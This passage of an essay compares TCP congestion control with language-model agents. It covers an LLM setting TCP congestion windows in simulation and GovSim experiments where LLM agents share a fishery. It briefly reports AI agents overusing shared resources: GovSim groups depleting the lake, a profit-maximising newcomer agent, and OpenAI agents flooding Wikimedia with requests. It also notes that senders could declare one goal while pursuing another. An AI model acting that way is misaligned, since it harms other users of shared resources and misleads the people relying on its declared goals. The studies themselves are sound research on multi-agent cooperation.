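They applied the condition to three programs on a 10 Mbit/s link, estimating each α from published or assumed requirements. A file transfer had an α of 0.879, a Skype call 1.245 and a Google Meet call 10. The limit was 4.375, and they concluded that Meet was too sensitive to coexist with the other two.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's simulations, the true limit was up to four times as high. Solving the paper's equations for these three programs gives about 5.4 Mbit/s for the file transfer, 4.4 for Skype and 0.2 for Meet. Meet gets more than zero, so the equilibrium is safe by the paper's definition, but the call needs 1 Mbit/s to work.

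Thaker and colleagues want designers to declare their algorithms' utility functions before deployment, so that engineers can find incompatible goals in advance. They recognise that a sender could declare one goal and pursue another, and suggest that a network might compare the sender's traffic with the rate expected from its declared goal. Even an honest declaration may be misleading if the controller is learned. Aurora's reward is public, but it isn't enough to predict how a controller trained alone on a link will behave when it shares one with a competing sender.

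### A language model sets the window

*CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) used a language model to choose the congestion window instead. The experiments used the network simulator ns-3 and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Ordinary TCP code handled the start of each connection and any timeouts, and the model set the window at certain moments in between.

In the first version, the sender called the model when delay passed 70% of the level at which a trial run had first lost a packet, but at most once every two seconds. In the second version, the sender called the model after every 800 ACKs, or about once a second for a single flow on a 10 Mbit/s link, and the model could also respond to packet loss. The model received recent values of the window, RTT, throughput and number of resent packets, and returned a new window.

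The second version's prompt listed twelve principles. The model should cut the window if delay rose without a gain in throughput, and cut it sharply if the sender had retransmitted any packets. If delay rose while the window was not shrinking, the model should assume that other senders were present and "try to maintain fairness across all senders". Any restraint in the results is therefore partly what the researchers asked for.

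With one flow on a 10 Mbit/s link, the first version used almost the whole link with an average RTT of 93 milliseconds, compared with 126 for NewReno. Every time the model cut the window, it cut exactly half. Qin and colleagues attribute this to networking textbooks in the model's training data. But the first version's prompt set 50% as the largest permitted cut, which seems a simpler explanation.

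They then ran three senders for two minutes on a fixed link and on three links that followed recorded mobile bandwidth. The table gives each sender's percentage of the link under the second version, with Jain's index calculated from those shares.

| Link | Three model-run senders | Jain's index | Two model-run senders | BBR | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 26, 36, 37 | 0.98 | 24, 27 | 48 | 0.91 |
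| Long Island | 33, 35, 28 | 0.99 | 9, 39 | 48 | 0.79 |
| 7 train | 33, 29, 34 | 1.00 | 15, 21 | 61 | 0.71 |
| Q train | 42, 27, 29 | 0.96 | 22, 11 | 66 | 0.66 |

Qin and colleagues write that the shares of the model-run senders differed by less than 5%, but their table shows differences of 11 and 15 percentage points on two of the links. The division was still fairly even. When one of the three senders ran BBR, that sender took about half to two thirds of the link. They say the first version also got a smaller share than NewReno, but they published shares only for the tests with BBR.

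The model lost capacity because it couldn't distinguish a new competing sender from a slower link, since both raise delay and reduce throughput. Slowing down is the right response to a slower link, but it gives capacity to a competing sender. When all three senders ran the same model, they responded to these signals in the same way and slowed down together, so none of them lost much. BBR did not slow down as they did, and it took the capacity they gave up. LEDBAT is designed to yield in this way, but here the model had been prompted to be fair and not to back off too much.

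Qin and colleagues then added a thirteenth principle, an instruction to "spike up like Bbr" when the model's window and throughput were low. BBR's share fell from 48% to 38% on the Long Island link and from 66% to 50% on the Q train link, where the average RTT rose by less than a millisecond. They tried the extra principle only against BBR, so its effect when every sender on a link uses it is unknown.

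Because the throttle is voluntary, the ease of this change matters more than the exact shares. A TCP user who wanted to be more aggressive had to modify the kernel, while the operator of a model-run sender only has to add a sentence to a prompt. An operator who keeps losing capacity to BBR would have a good reason to add it.

These were small tests of a single, fairly weak model. A model that answers once a second can also adjust its window only about once every eleven round trips at an RTT of 90 milliseconds. Qin and colleagues list computing cost, unstable decisions and real-world deployment as unsolved problems. It seems unlikely that anyone will soon run ordinary Internet traffic this way.

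### Agents that share a fishery

Language-model agents are more likely to decide how many web pages or database queries to request than how quickly to send packets. The experiments closest to this situation have a group of agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this kind. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

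Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. The same happens if four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 15.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario, and counted the runs that lasted twelve months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months |
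|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 |

Most of the other models also failed every time. All these models are more than two years old, so their survival rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. The experiments on what helped or harmed cooperation are more useful.

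When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion, agents running the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more. When the agents could talk, they mostly negotiated and shared information. Excuses and punishment together made up only about 1% of what they said.

A newcomer could undermine the agreements. In one test, four GPT-4o agents spent three months together before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate dropped from 53% to 33%. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less, whereas TCP flows have no way to persuade a new flow to send less.

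Adding a reminder to the prompt had a larger effect. The reminder stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and with it the groups lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues based it on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also included the correct limit for that month, so besides receiving a moral argument, the agents didn't have to calculate the limit themselves.

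The arithmetic probably mattered a good deal. In a separate test, the models had to choose a sustainable catch on their own, and even the best did so at most 30% of the time. Their scores closely tracked how long their groups survived in GovSim, so many of these failures look more like miscalculation than greed. TCP avoids the problem because AIMD doesn't require a sender to know the link's capacity or the number of other senders.

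### Laws, penalties and expulsion

GovSim gave its agents no formal power to punish anyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write laws for their fishery and vote on them. The laws can penalise excessive catches, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member.

Letting the agents write and vote on laws raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when a sustainable catch could feed all five. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed them all. In that case, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted them down.

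A congested link is usually closer to the first case, because every flow can continue at a lower rate. It also recovers as soon as senders slow down, while a collapsed fishery stays empty. More importantly, GovSim's agents, unlike TCP senders, know how many others there are and can see every catch. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim without the discussion or the universalization reminder, which makes it somewhat closer to a network, although the agents still see everyone's past catches.

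The fishery experiments are therefore better evidence about a few AI companies whose agents share a known quota and can check each other's use of it. They don't measure how a model would control a sending rate. Even for the quota case, the groups are unrealistically uniform, because all agents in a group run the same model in both *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). Qin's senders shared well with copies of themselves but lost out to conventional algorithms. The second paper's models include GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which are well behind the current ones.

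GovSim's agents also can't fish outside the rules, because the simulator processes every catch. Agents on the open Internet have no such simulator. After the millions of requests to Wikimedia, OpenAI admitted that its agents had behaved unpredictably, so a developer can't assume that instructions alone will restrain them.
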